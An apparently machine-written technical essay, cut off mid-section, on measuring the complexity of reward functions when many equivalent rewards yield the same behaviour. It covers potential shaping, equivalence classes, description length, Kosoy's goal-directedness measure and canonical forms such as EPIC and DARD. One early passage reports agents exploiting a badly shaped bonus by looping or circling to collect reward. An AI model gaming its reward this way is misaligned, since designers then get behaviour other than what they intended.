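# How to Measure the Complexity of a Reward When Many Rewards Give the Same Behaviour: Shortest Equivalent, Canonical Form or Number of Encodings

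## Rewards, equivalent rewards and the bits needed to state a goal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act from a numerical reward. A designer writes a reward function, and a training procedure searches for a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, that collects a lot of reward. Goal attribution starts instead from existing behaviour, such as that of a mouse in a maze or a trained neural network. An observer claims that the behaviour is optimal, or nearly so, for a stated reward function in a stated environment. "The mouse is trying to reach the cheese" is a loose claim of this kind.

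The claim is more convincing when the reward is short to state. But infinitely many rewards produce exactly the same behaviour. Some fit on one line while others fill pages, and the behaviour alone does not single out any of them. Measuring how many bits a goal takes therefore requires a rule that turns the lengths of many equivalent rewards into one number. There are three natural candidates: the length of the shortest equivalent reward, the length of a standard form, and a figure based on the combined weight of all the ways to write down any equivalent reward.

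### A world with four cells

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function (the "dynamics") that gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. It also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′) that assigns a number to each step, and a discount γ between 0 and 1. The return of a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is

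R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

so the same reward is worth less the later it comes. An action is optimal in a state if no other action there leads to a higher expected return, assuming the best possible play afterwards. A policy is optimal if it takes only optimal actions, in every state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this is slightly stricter than earning the highest expected return from the start, because a policy can blunder for free in states it never visits.

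The arithmetic below uses a small original example. In a two-by-two grid, A is top left, B top right, C bottom left and G bottom right. The agent starts in A and can try to move up, down, left or right. A move into a wall leaves it where it is, and the episode ends when it arrives at G. The reward is 1 for arriving at G and 0 for everything else, and the discount factor is 0.9. Arriving on the second step is worth 0.9, arriving on the third 0.81, and never arriving 0. The optimal actions are down from B, right from C, and either down or right from A.

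This reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero on almost every step, whereas a dense reward is non-zero on most steps. The same goal can have both a sparse and a dense form, as the table further down shows for this grid. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, nevertheless use the share of non-zero rewards as a proxy for how simple a reward is.

### Why a short reward counts for more

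Attributing a goal to an agent is uninformative without some limit on the goal's length. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that for any policy in any environment, there is a reward function under which that policy is optimal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives one such reward function, which is 1 whenever the agent does what the policy π prescribes and 0 otherwise. If episodes can end, a safer variant gives 0 for following π and −1 for each departure from it, so that the agent cannot gain by prolonging the episode. Both reward functions just restate the policy, so they take about as many bits to describe as the policy does and don't explain the behaviour.

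*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example. A mechanical description of its policy network is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the goal of winning at Go can be stated in a sentence. For a falling stone, the mechanical description works better, because Newton's laws predict the path more directly than a goal of reaching the ground, which doesn't explain why the path is a parabola.

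In a larger grid, a goal that takes only a few bits to state can rule out all but a tiny fraction of policies (this calculation is also original). Suppose the grid has ten rows and ten columns, so that seven bits are enough to name any cell as the goal, and the goal is in a corner. Each of the other 99 cells needs one of four actions, so there are 4⁹⁹ deterministic policies, and specifying one takes 198 bits. Two different moves lead closer to the goal in 81 of the cells, but only one does in the 18 cells that share the goal's row or column. Therefore 2⁸¹ policies are optimal for reaching the corner, and a policy chosen at random would be one of them with probability 2⁸¹/2¹⁹⁸, or 2⁻¹¹⁷.

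The same count shows why description length matters in general. In a language of the kind defined below, an observer can state at most 2^L rewards using descriptions of at most L bits. If each reward makes a fraction f of all policies optimal, then at most a fraction 2^L × f of policies is optimal for at least one of these rewards. When f is 2⁻¹¹⁷ and L is 20, that fraction is at most 2⁻⁹⁷, so a match by luck is practically impossible. When L is 117, the bound reaches 1 and no longer excludes anything, so the observer may have searched until a reward fitted.

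Shortness is not enough by itself. The reward that is zero everywhere is about as short as a reward can be, but every policy is optimal for it, so f is 1 and the attribution rules nothing out. Shortness also doesn't help if the observer can choose how badly the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an agent that pursues a reward and an agent that minimises its negative behave identically and have descriptions of similar length, so a preference for simplicity cannot decide between them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which scores a policy by how well a utility function fixed in advance predicts it, has the same symmetry, so a mouse that avoids cheese as thoroughly as it can scores as high as one that seeks it out. Goal attribution in the sense used here removes that freedom by fixing the planner, so the behaviour has to score well on the reward, not just be related to it.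 This does not settle which of many equivalent rewards to count.

### Potential shaping

The best-known source of equivalent rewards is the practice of adding extra rewards to guide training. Designers do this because sparse rewards are hard to learn from, but carelessly chosen extra rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper of the same title, gives an example with a bicycle. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so the agent can move back and forth forever and gain 1 per cycle. Something similar happened in practice when an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 rode in circles around its starting point.

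The repair is to charge for the way back. Choose any function Φ of the states, the potential, and replace the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. To see why it is harmless, add up the extra terms along a run of T steps. Step t contributes γ^(t+1)Φ(s at t+1) − γ^tΦ(s at t). The first part of each contribution cancels the second part of the next one, and only the two ends of the chain survive:

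γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the discount is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The same calculation holds from any state s and after any first action, so shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in s. This preserves both the ranking of the actions and the gaps between their values. Because the gaps don't change, near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal, as Klassen remarks.

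If the episode stops at step T, the term γ^TΦ(s_T) does not vanish, and the agent can influence it by choosing when and where to stop. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires Φ to be zero at terminal states, and the four-cell grid follows that convention.

The table lists three rewards for the grid. The second is the first shaped with Φ, where Φ is minus the number of steps to G: −2 in A, −1 in B and C, and 0 in G. The third is −1 for every step.

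| | Goal reward | Shaped by distance | Step cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, or A to C | 0 | 1.1 | −1 |
| Bump into a wall in A | 0 | 0.2 | −1 |
| B to A, or C to A | 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Bump into a wall in B or C | 0 | 0.1 | −1 |
| B to G, or C to G | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| *Return: straight to G* | 0.9 | 2.9 | −1.9 |
| *Return: one bump in A, then to G* | 0.81 | 2.81 | −2.71 |
| *Return: bump in A for ever* | 0 | 2 | −10 |

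The second column rewards the agent with 0.2 for walking into a wall, but this gives it no advantage. These rewards add up to only 2 over an endless run, and every other return from A also rises by 2, which is −Φ(A). The third column is also equivalent to the first, though less obviously. It results from multiplying the goal reward by 9, then shaping it with Φ equal to 10 everywhere except at G. A step between ordinary cells then gives 0 + 9 − 10, and a step into G gives 9 + 0 − 10, so both are −1. Each return is accordingly 9 times the one in the first column, minus 10.

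Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) prove in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that potential shaping is the only kind of hint that a designer who knows nothing about the environment's dynamics can add to any reward without ever changing which policies are optimal. Doubling a reward R is also safe, and amounts to adding R to itself, but adding the same R to a different reward could change which policies are optimal. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) show in *Calculus on MDPs* that the result still holds when the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, provided that wherever two next states are possible, different actions can lead to them.

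### Three classes of equivalent rewards

How many rewards count as "the same goal" depends on how much behaviour they must share. Three definitions matter here, and each counts more rewards as the same goal than the one before.

The *shaping class* of a reward contains every reward that can be made from it by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number. All three columns of the table belong to one shaping class. Determining which rewards are in a shaping class requires the discount and the list of terminal states, but not the transition probabilities.

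The *ordering class* contains all rewards that rank every policy, including bad ones, the same way in one given environment. It also allows what Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call S′-redistribution, which is any change to R that keeps the expected reward of each state and action the same. Suppose that moving right from A succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent in A. Adding 1 to the reward for succeeding and subtracting 4 from the reward for staying put changes the expected reward by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. Rewards for impossible steps, such as a diagonal jump from A to G, can take any value. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution can turn one into the other. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable, but the starting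 distribution makes no difference.

The *optimal-policy class* contains every reward that has the same optimal actions as the original in every state. Adding a penalty of 5 for each bump into a wall to the goal reward of the four-cell grid leaves the optimal actions unchanged, because bumping was never optimal. But shuttling between A and B for ever used to tie with bumping in A for ever, at 0 each, and now bumping has a return of −50. The new reward is therefore in the optimal-policy class but outside the ordering class. Skalse and Abate also describe the optimal-policy class exactly. A reward R₂ belongs to it if and only if there is a function ψ of the states for which the expected value of R₂ + γψ(s′) equals ψ(s) when the action is optimal under the original reward, and is less than ψ(s) when it is not. ψ(s) is then the best achievable return from s under R₂.

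These classes are large even in a tiny world. In the original, deterministic four-cell grid, a reward consists of 48 numbers, one for each combination of three non-terminal states, four actions and four next states. Each of the 12 state-action pairs has three impossible next states, so S′-redistribution leaves 36 numbers free. Shaping adds 3, one for each non-terminal state, and scaling adds 1. In total, 40 of the 48 dimensions don't affect how the reward ranks policies.

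The two wider classes depend heavily on the dynamics. Skalse and colleagues prove in the 2023 paper that if the transition probabilities for some state and action change, two rewards that were equivalent under S′-redistribution can have any expected rewards for that state and action. An attribution at the level of the ordering class is therefore a claim about one environment. Rewards in the same shaping class, however, still share optimal policies when the dynamics change.

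### Counting bits

A description language is a rule that turns strings of zeros and ones into objects, here reward functions. The length ℓ(p) is the number of bits in the string p, and D(p) is the reward that p describes. The relevant languages are self-delimiting, meaning that no valid description is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one stops. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives a simple way to make an n-bit string self-delimiting, which is to put n ones and a zero in front of it. The result has 2n + 1 bits. Encoding only the string's length this way, then adding the string itself, reduces the total to about n + 2 log₂ n + 1 bits.

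If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and read the tosses as bits, the sequence begins with the description p with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)). In a self-delimiting language, no description is the beginning of another, so the sequence cannot begin with two different descriptions. The probabilities 2^(−ℓ(p)) therefore sum to at most 1 over all descriptions, which is the Kraft inequality. It follows that at most 2^L rewards have descriptions of L bits or fewer, because each such reward contributes at least 2^(−L) to the sum.

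A language can be narrow, with a word for each cell and little else, or universal, meaning able to express any computation. In a universal language the descriptions are programs, and the length of the shortest program for an object is its Kolmogorov complexity, K. Because a compiler can translate programs from one universal language into another, the two values of K differ by at most the length of a compiler, whatever the object. But that constant can be arbitrarily large, as Armstrong and Mindermann stress. No program computes K for every object, though finding a short program for an object gives an upper bound on its K. In the four-cell grid, where six bits are enough to name any of the 64 deterministic policies, a three-bit difference in K means nothing. A three-bit difference in description length in a narrow language is exact, but it holds only for that language.

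The observer still has to choose a language for describing goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Description length does not refute this, but it makes the observer's choice of language explicit, so others can inspect it and replace it.

The second choice is what the description may assume. Grünwald and Vitányi define the conditional complexity K(x|y) as the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. For a reward, the natural y is the environment, including its states, dynamics and ending rule. A reward's description can be much shorter when the environment is given. Without it, a description of the goal reward in the four-cell grid has to specify the cells. With it, the description only has to identify G. The step-cost reward can be described as "minus one, always", without identifying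 G, because the ending rule already contains the goal.

Rewards take real values, so a program for a reward must compute R(s, a, s′) to any requested precision. Almost all members of a shaping class have no finite description, because the class has a free real number for every non-terminal state and there are only countably many programs. The calculations below exclude these members, as if their length were infinite.

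### Three rules

There are now two layers of redundancy. Many programs describe the same reward, if only because any program can be padded with instructions that do nothing, and many rewards lie in the same class. Let 𝒞 be a class of any of the three kinds.

The **shortest-member rule** takes the shortest description of any reward in the class:

K_min(𝒞) = min { ℓ(p) : D(p) ∈ 𝒞 }.

The **canonical-form rule** first picks one standard reward R_𝒞 from the class by a fixed procedure, such as the one Jenner and colleagues give for shaping classes, and then takes the shortest description of that:

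K_can(𝒞) = min { ℓ(p) : D(p) = R_𝒞 }.

The **class-mass rule** adds up the weight of every description of every member and converts the total back into bits:

K_mass(𝒞) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), with the sum over all p such that D(p) ∈ 𝒞.

The sum is the probability that random tosses of the coin produce an encoding of some reward in the class. By the Kraft inequality, this probability is at most 1, so K_mass is never negative.

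The three numbers always fall in the same order. The sum in the class-mass rule includes the term for the shortest description, 2^(−K_min), and all its other terms are positive, so the total is at least 2^(−K_min). Taking −log₂ reverses the inequality, which gives K_mass ≤ K_min. The standard reward, for its part, is one member of the class among others, and the shortest description of one member cannot be shorter than the shortest description of any. Hence

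K_mass(𝒞) ≤ K_min(𝒞) ≤ K_can(𝒞).

The second inequality requires the standard reward to be a member of the class. It may fail if the procedure outputs some other object, such as a table of optimal actions.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that only three rewards in a class have descriptions. The first has two, of 5 and 6 bits, the second has one of 6 bits, and the third, which is the canonical form, has one of 8 bits. The shortest-member rule gives 5 bits and the canonical-form rule gives 8. The weights add up to 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/64 + 1/256, or 17/256, so the class-mass rule gives about 3.9 bits. Under suitable conditions the three rules agree up to a constant, but the definitions alone don't guarantee this.

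An ordering class contains the shaping class of each of its members, so its shortest member is no longer than the shortest member of any of those shaping classes, and its mass is at least as large as theirs. Its standard form can be longer or shorter, since a wider class may have a different standard reward.

Published measures of agency treat equivalent goals differently, mostly without comment. Xu and Rivera write out a 2023 definition by Kosoy that uses the single utility function whose complexity differs most from that of the policy. Only one description of the goal counts, as in the shortest-member rule. Orseau and colleagues instead average over all goals, and in the general version of their method each goal has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. The weights of equivalent goals are then added together, as in the class-mass rule.

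## Taking the shortest reward in the class

The argument for the shortest-member rule rests on four premises:

- P1: Someone who attributes a goal to an agent makes a claim about behaviour, namely about which policies are good ones.
- P2: Two equivalent rewards express the same claim.
- P3: The complexity of a claim should not depend on how someone happened to word it.
- P4: Since any wording will do, the fair charge is the length of the shortest one.

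P1 to P3 also support the other two rules, because those give one number to the whole class too. Only P4 favours the minimum, and the earlier bound on lucky matches gives it some support. In the ten-by-ten grid, if the episode ends at the goal, a fraction 2⁻¹¹⁷ of policies is optimal for any goal cell, as it was for the corner. A random policy therefore matches one of the seven-bit goals with probability at most 2⁻¹¹⁰. If the observer first shapes the reward with a potential that assigns an arbitrary whole number from 0 to 255 to each of the other 99 cells, the description grows by 792 bits to 799. With that length the bound would be 2⁶⁸², which excludes nothing, although the claim about behaviour hasn't changed.

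The main support for P2 is an analogy with language. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat a reward as a piece of syntax whose meaning is a preference ordering over policies. On this view, potential shaping resembles turning an active sentence into a passive one.

P2 is weaker for the optimal-policy class, whose members may have only the best behaviour in common. P3 is also limited. Abel and Ho point out that "cook at home more" may be a better starting point for planning than "eat out less", since it is easier to think of one dish than of all the restaurants to avoid. The rule measures only the claim about behaviour, so an observer can't assume that an agent stores its goal in the shortest form.

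### Sparse, small or smooth

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, carry out a minimisation of this kind, though they don't count bits. They want to help people inspect a reward that a machine has learned from human feedback. Such a reward may be hard to read merely because it is shaped, so they look for an equivalent one that is easier:

r′ = the reward r̂ with the lowest cost J(r̂), among all r̂ equivalent to r.

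"Equivalent" here means equal up to potential shaping. The definition leaves out rescaling because the paper's plots can handle any scale. The potential Φ is a table in small worlds and a neural network in larger ones, and gradient descent adjusts it to lower J. J must be differentiable, but r can be a black box because the method only needs to evaluate it.

For J, Jenner and Gleave use the average of |r| over a set of steps, known as the L1 cost, or the average of log(1 + |r|). These are more practical than counting the steps with a non-zero reward, because that count is not differentiable and a learned reward is rarely exactly zero. Two other choices for J measure smoothness by replacing |r| in these formulas with the absolute difference between the rewards of two consecutive steps.

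The choice of what to minimise can change the answer, as a calculation made for this report shows for the four-cell grid. The calculation weights the 12 possible steps equally and, for smoothness, the 40 possible pairs of consecutive steps equally. All three rewards in the table come from the goal reward by shaping alone. The second uses Φ = 1 in B and C and Φ = 0.9 in A, so it gives 0 for every optimal move, −0.09 for a bump in A, −0.1 for a bump in B or C, and −0.19 for a step back to A. The third uses Φ = 10/9 in all three cells.

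| | Non-zero steps | Average size (L1) | Average change (smoothness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 2 of 12 | 0.167 | 0.150 |
| Penalties for wrong moves | 8 of 12 | 0.080 | 0.077 |
| Constant −1/9 | 12 of 12 | 0.111 | 0 |

A different reward is shortest under each of the three measures, and no other potential does better on any of them. The L1 cost is meant as a stand-in for sparsity, but it is lowest for a reward that is non-zero on two thirds of the steps. This is because raising Φ by a small amount ε in every cell except G cuts the two rewards for reaching G by ε each and adds 0.1ε to the size of each of the other ten, so it removes 2ε from the total and adds ε. In a ten-by-ten grid with the same rules, there are 394 other steps, so the same change would add 39.4ε. A dense reward is therefore less likely to have a lower L1 cost than the sparse one in larger worlds.

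Jenner and Gleave use grids with ten rows and ten columns. In the Goal grid, the reward is 1 on a single square and 0 elsewhere. They shaped it with the distance to the goal, with minus that distance, and with random numbers, and each time the minimisation found a reward close to the sparse original. In the Path grid, the original reward favours a diagonal route to the goal. It is not sparse, so its L1 cost is fairly high, but the shaped versions have even higher L1 costs, and the minimisation again found a reward similar to the original. The exact form of the cost function made little difference.

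They also tried mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. This world has infinitely many steps, so they plotted the reward along runs by an expert driver. When they shaped the true reward with a linear potential, the method recovered the true reward exactly, apart from a constant shift. With a more complicated potential, some structure remained, though much less than before.

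Rewards learned from synthetic demonstrations, or from synthetic comparisons between pieces of behaviour, were harder to simplify. In the grids, the reward learned from comparisons still looked very noisy after the minimisation, although the goal stood out a little more. The reward learned from demonstrations was even further from the true one, and shaping could not remove the difference. In mountain car, rewards learned from comparisons became clearly simpler but stayed noisy.

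Jenner and Gleave conclude that the learning methods had not just found a shaped version of the true reward. This is reasonable, because their method did recover simple rewards where they existed. Counting dimensions also supports the conclusion. In the ten-by-ten version of the grid used here, a potential has 99 free numbers, while the reward has 396, one for each possible step. If every step has independent noise, shaping can remove at most 99 dimensions of it, leaving at least 297. The shortest-member rule would count all of the remaining noise as complexity, even if it were too small to affect any decision.

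A wider class would absorb more of the noise, and Jenner and Gleave think the class defined by potential shaping is too small in one sense. It guarantees the same optimal policies under all possible dynamics, which is more than users usually need. If they know something about the dynamics, they could treat more rewards as equivalent and find a simpler one. The class is also too big in another sense, because shaping can make a reward easier or harder to learn from, so two "equivalent" rewards may produce different agents in practice. This second worry matters for predicting the result of training, but less for goal attribution, which starts from existing behaviour.

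They also advise against relying on a single cost function. A reward that isn't sparse can still be easy to understand, for example if it takes one value in each of two regions. They suggest minimising several cost functions, where a low value on any one is sufficient but not necessary for readability, and showing the user all the results. Description length in a universal language would cover these cases with one number, since a reward with any of these patterns can be written as a short program. But description length is uncomputable and can't be minimised by gradient descent.

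### What the language and the environment supply

Changing the universal language shifts K_min, like K, by at most the length of a compiler, but it may also change which member of the class is shortest. The constant can also be exploited. Armstrong and Mindermann note that one can design a language in which a favoured answer is the single digit 0 and every alternative is extremely long.

Allowing the description to use the environment can matter even more. Suppose every cell in a maze has the same small negative reward except the exit, which has a reward of 1. With the map supplied, a program for this reward only has to recognise the exit, so its length is the same whether the maze has 100 cells or 10,000. Without the map, naming the exit takes 7 bits in the small maze and 14 in the large one. A table that lists one of four moves for every cell takes 200 bits in the small maze and 20,000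 in the large one, and most such tables can't be compressed. The description of a reward with an arbitrary number in each cell also grows in proportion to the number of cells.

Length given the environment therefore suits a claim like "it is trying to get out", which an observer may want to make about many mazes at once. But a short description doesn't always reveal a goal. "Always go left" is short in any maze, yet hardly anyone would say that an agent doing this was pursuing a goal. The length of the reward therefore needs to be compared with the length of a description of the behaviour itself.

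### The reward that copies the policy

The need for such a comparison is clearest with the earlier reward that restates a policy π, with 0 for following it and −1 for each departure. A program for it takes a state and an action, runs π on the state, checks whether the result is the same action and prints the number. Only the part that runs π depends on the policy, so

K(R_π) ≤ K(π) + c,

where c is the length of the rest. Every policy, however pointless, is thus optimal for some reward at most c bits longer than the policy. If several actions are optimal in a state, the program can give 0 for all of them. The result belongs to the optimal-policy class of the original reward, so K_min for that class is never more than c bits above the length of a list of its optimal actions.

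The narrower classes usually exclude the copying reward. Shaping leaves the gaps between action values unchanged, and scaling multiplies them all by the same number. In the four-cell grid, the gaps are 0.09, 0.1 and 0.19 under the goal reward, but always 1 under the copying reward, so no combination of shaping and scaling turns one reward into the other. Since the dynamics are deterministic, the copying reward is outside the ordering class too. But the objection remains, because an observer can still attribute the copying reward instead of the goal reward.

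One response is to count only the bits that the reward saves compared with describing the behaviour directly. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* defines an agent's "telos" as the complexity of its behaviour, plus a constant for the conversion, minus the complexity of the simplest utility function (over whole histories, not single steps) that the behaviour optimises. A function that just copies the behaviour saves no bits. Every behaviour optimises the function that is zero everywhere, so the essay adds the number of bits needed to pick out the behaviour from all the others that optimise the same function.

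In the ten-by-ten grid, describing the policy directly takes 198 bits if all policies count equally. Describing it through the corner goal takes 88 bits, 7 for the goal and 81 to choose among its 2⁸¹ optimal policies. This saves 110 bits, which matches the bound of 2⁻¹¹⁰ on the probability of a match by chance. The zero reward saves nothing, because every policy is optimal under it and picking out this one still takes all 198 bits.

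But this calculation treats the policy as a table. If the grid is supplied, a universal language can describe the policy much more briefly: "play optimally for this corner, and break the 81 ties as follows". That takes 88 bits plus a constant, so the saving almost disappears. The same happens in any finite environment that is supplied without counting towards the description's length, because a program that finds optimal policies is short. That is also why all three rules tend towards the length of the policy. The essay's own definition avoids the problem because its agent faces an unknown environment, and the ideal method for predicting that environment is not computable.

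### Charging for computation

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, met this difficulty when defining what she calls goal-directed intelligence. Any utility function U can qualify, and so can any prior ζ, which represents what the agent believes about its environment. Both have to be paid for. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a U and a ζ such that every policy π′ whose expected utility is at least as high as that of π satisfies

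C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g.

C is a measure of complexity, ζ₀ is a standard prior that favours simple environments, and D_KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) measures how far ζ departs from that prior. In words, the simplest way of doing as well as π must be at least g more complex than the beliefs and the utility function combined.

If C were just description length, this would seem to rule out any large g, since "the optimal policy for U and ζ" describes a policy in about K(U) + K(ζ) bits. Kosoy therefore included the cost of computation. She represents each policy, utility function and environment as a finite machine run by a circuit, and a program prints the circuit. There are five costs:

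- the length of the program
- the size of the circuit, as a measure of running time
- the memory used in running, which is the larger of the circuit's depth and the logarithm of the number of states
- the time the program takes to print the circuit
- the memory it needs for that

For a trained agent, the last two correspond roughly to the resources used in training. C is a weighted sum of the five, with logarithms of the times, so that searching through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much to C as writing down n bits. Perfect chess then has a short goal but a policy that requires very large resources.

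Kosoy's measure implicitly uses the shortest-member rule, with C in place of length. If two utility functions rank all policies the same way under ζ, the same policies π′ do at least as well as π under both. The left side of the inequality is therefore the same for both, and the function with the lower C allows a larger g, so only the member of the class with the lowest C matters. The choice of beliefs adds another kind of redundancy. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) notes in a footnote that some joint changes to the prior and the utility function leave the decision problem the same. For example, an outcome with probability 0.5 and utility 1 contributes as much to expected utility as one with probability 0.25 and utility 2. Kosoy suggests trying to recover only the product of the prior and the utility function.

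Kosoy's reply to the copying objection follows from the inequality. A critic argued that any way of compressing the copying reward also compresses the policy, so the policy can never be much more complex than the reward. She agreed that this holds for the copying reward, which is about as complex as the policy and therefore gives a g near zero. But the copying reward is only one candidate. The definition uses the best U, which may be far simpler than the policy, and a high score requires such a U.

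She later corrected her claim that the definition needs a penalty for computation. A large g is still possible with plain description length K if ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, which mixes all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. The mixture itself is not computable, so there may be no program that can match the optimal policy, in which case g is infinite.

This correction is of limited help with agents that can be built. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, which proposes a related measure without a penalty for computation, a reader considered a program that approximates the ideal policy for U with an accuracy set by a number n. The Ackermann function grows so fast that a few symbols can specify an enormous n. The program can therefore be an extremely strong optimiser but barely longer than U, which gives it a low score. Kosoy agreed, called the unbounded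 measure a toy model and referred back to the version that penalises computation. The case for that penalty is at least as strong in a known finite grid, where a short program can find the optimal policy exactly.

*PreDCA*, an account of an alignment protocol by Kosoy, has a later formula in which a utility function's probability is proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a random policy does at least as well as the agent].

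How well the copying function scores here depends on how "random" policies are chosen. Suppose that in the ten-by-ten grid a policy counts as good only if it is optimal in every cell, and that the agent's policy is "right until the wall, then down", which might take 20 bits. (These numbers are this report's own.) If all policies are equally likely, the corner goal scores 2⁻⁷/2⁻¹¹⁷, or 2¹¹⁰. The copying function, which accepts only the agent's exact policy, scores much higher, at 2⁻²⁰/2⁻¹⁹⁸, or 2¹⁷⁸. Commenters on *PreDCA* noticed this problem and proposed making simpler policies more likely. A random policy then matches the agent's with probability of about 2⁻²⁰, and the copying function's score falls to about 1. A simple goal can then score higher, but only if no equally short program plays as well, so the amount of computation matters here too.

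### When the planner is also unknown

So far the agent has been assumed to plan well. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and ask the observer to find both a reward and a planner, which is a function that turns rewards into policies. They describe three degenerate pairs that fit any policy π:

- the zero reward, with a planner that outputs π whatever the reward is
- the copying reward, with a greedy planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward
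- the negated copying reward, with a planner that always takes the action with the lowest

All three are at most a small constant longer than the shortest pair of any kind that fits π. Applying that pair's planner to its reward produces π, and a few fixed instructions then turn π into any of the three. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "c-reasonable" if this constant is at most c, and they argue that ordinary programming languages can express the necessary instructions briefly. The same reasoning supports their result about a goal and its negative, since negating both the planner and the reward adds only a few instructions.

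Goal attribution here fixes an optimal planner, which excludes the planner that ignores its reward and the one that seeks the worst outcome. It still allows the copying reward, because π is optimal for that reward. In a known finite environment, the copying reward's length is also within a constant of the length of the shortest reward with exactly the same optimal actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that penalising running time would help when the planner is not fixed. The greedy planner has to run π once for every available action to compare their rewards, but a planner that can read the reward's source code can recognise the copying reward, extract π and run it once. The planner that ignores its reward doesn't have this overhead. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner also fails, since one of the pairs has a trivial reward and the other two have a trivial planner.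 Some people suggested to them that the reward and the planner should be about equally complex. This would exclude all three pairs, but an observer could still meet this condition by using one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest.

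## The length of a standard form

The canonical-form rule avoids the search through an infinite class that the shortest-member rule requires. A fixed procedure turns every reward in the class into the same standard reward, much as 2/4 and 50/100 both reduce to 1/2, and the observer measures only that standard reward. Several such procedures already exist, although researchers built them for a different purpose.

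### What the procedure must guarantee

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a canonicalisation function as a linear map c from rewards to rewards. The output c(R) must differ from R only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and two rewards must have the same output exactly when those operations turn one into the other.

Both properties matter for length. If c(R) fell outside the class of R, the observer would be measuring a different goal. If two members of a class had different outputs, the result would again depend on how someone worded the goal. Linearity is useful for comparing rewards, but it isn't needed to measure length.

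The map c does not standardise the scale of the reward, so Skalse and colleagues then divide c(R) by a norm, a measure of its overall size. A norm can introduce square roots, which make it awkward to count bits. If all the values are fractions, it is more convenient to multiply them by the positive number that makes them whole numbers with no common factor. The bit counts below are original to this report and use this scaling.

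### EPIC, DARD and levelling

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a standard form as part of a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison):

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

S and S′ are states drawn independently from one distribution, and A is an action drawn from another. The observer chooses both distributions. Shaping R with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. The second term contributes −γΦ(s′) and the third +Φ(s), which cancel this addition, and the last term removes the remaining averages. Transition probabilities don't appear, so the form is the same whatever the dynamics. EPIC's form therefore suits the shaping class, but not the ordering class, because it doesn't remove the effect of S′-redistribution.

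Suppose a world has 100 cells, episodes never end, and the reward is 1 for entering a single goal cell and 0 otherwise (this example and the corridor below are original to this report). With uniform weights, a random next state is the goal with probability 0.01, so each of the three averages is 0.01 before discounting. The correction is 0.01γ − 0.01 − 0.01γ = −0.01, so the standard form is 0.99 for entering the goal and −0.01 for everything else.

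With four actions, there are 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state. The original reward is non-zero on 400 of them and the standard form on all 40,000. A language that lists non-zero entries needs a hundred times as many entries for the standard form, but a language with subtraction needs only a few more symbols. The values in the standard form also depend on the weights on the states. If the observer takes these weights from data in which the agent is at the goal half the time, the values become 0.5 and −0.5.

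EPIC's averages include steps between any two states, even impossible ones. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that a learned reward is unreliable on such steps. A reward model for a home robot has never seen the robot teleport across a room, so its value for that step is arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), requires a model of the dynamics as well as a distribution over actions:

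C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

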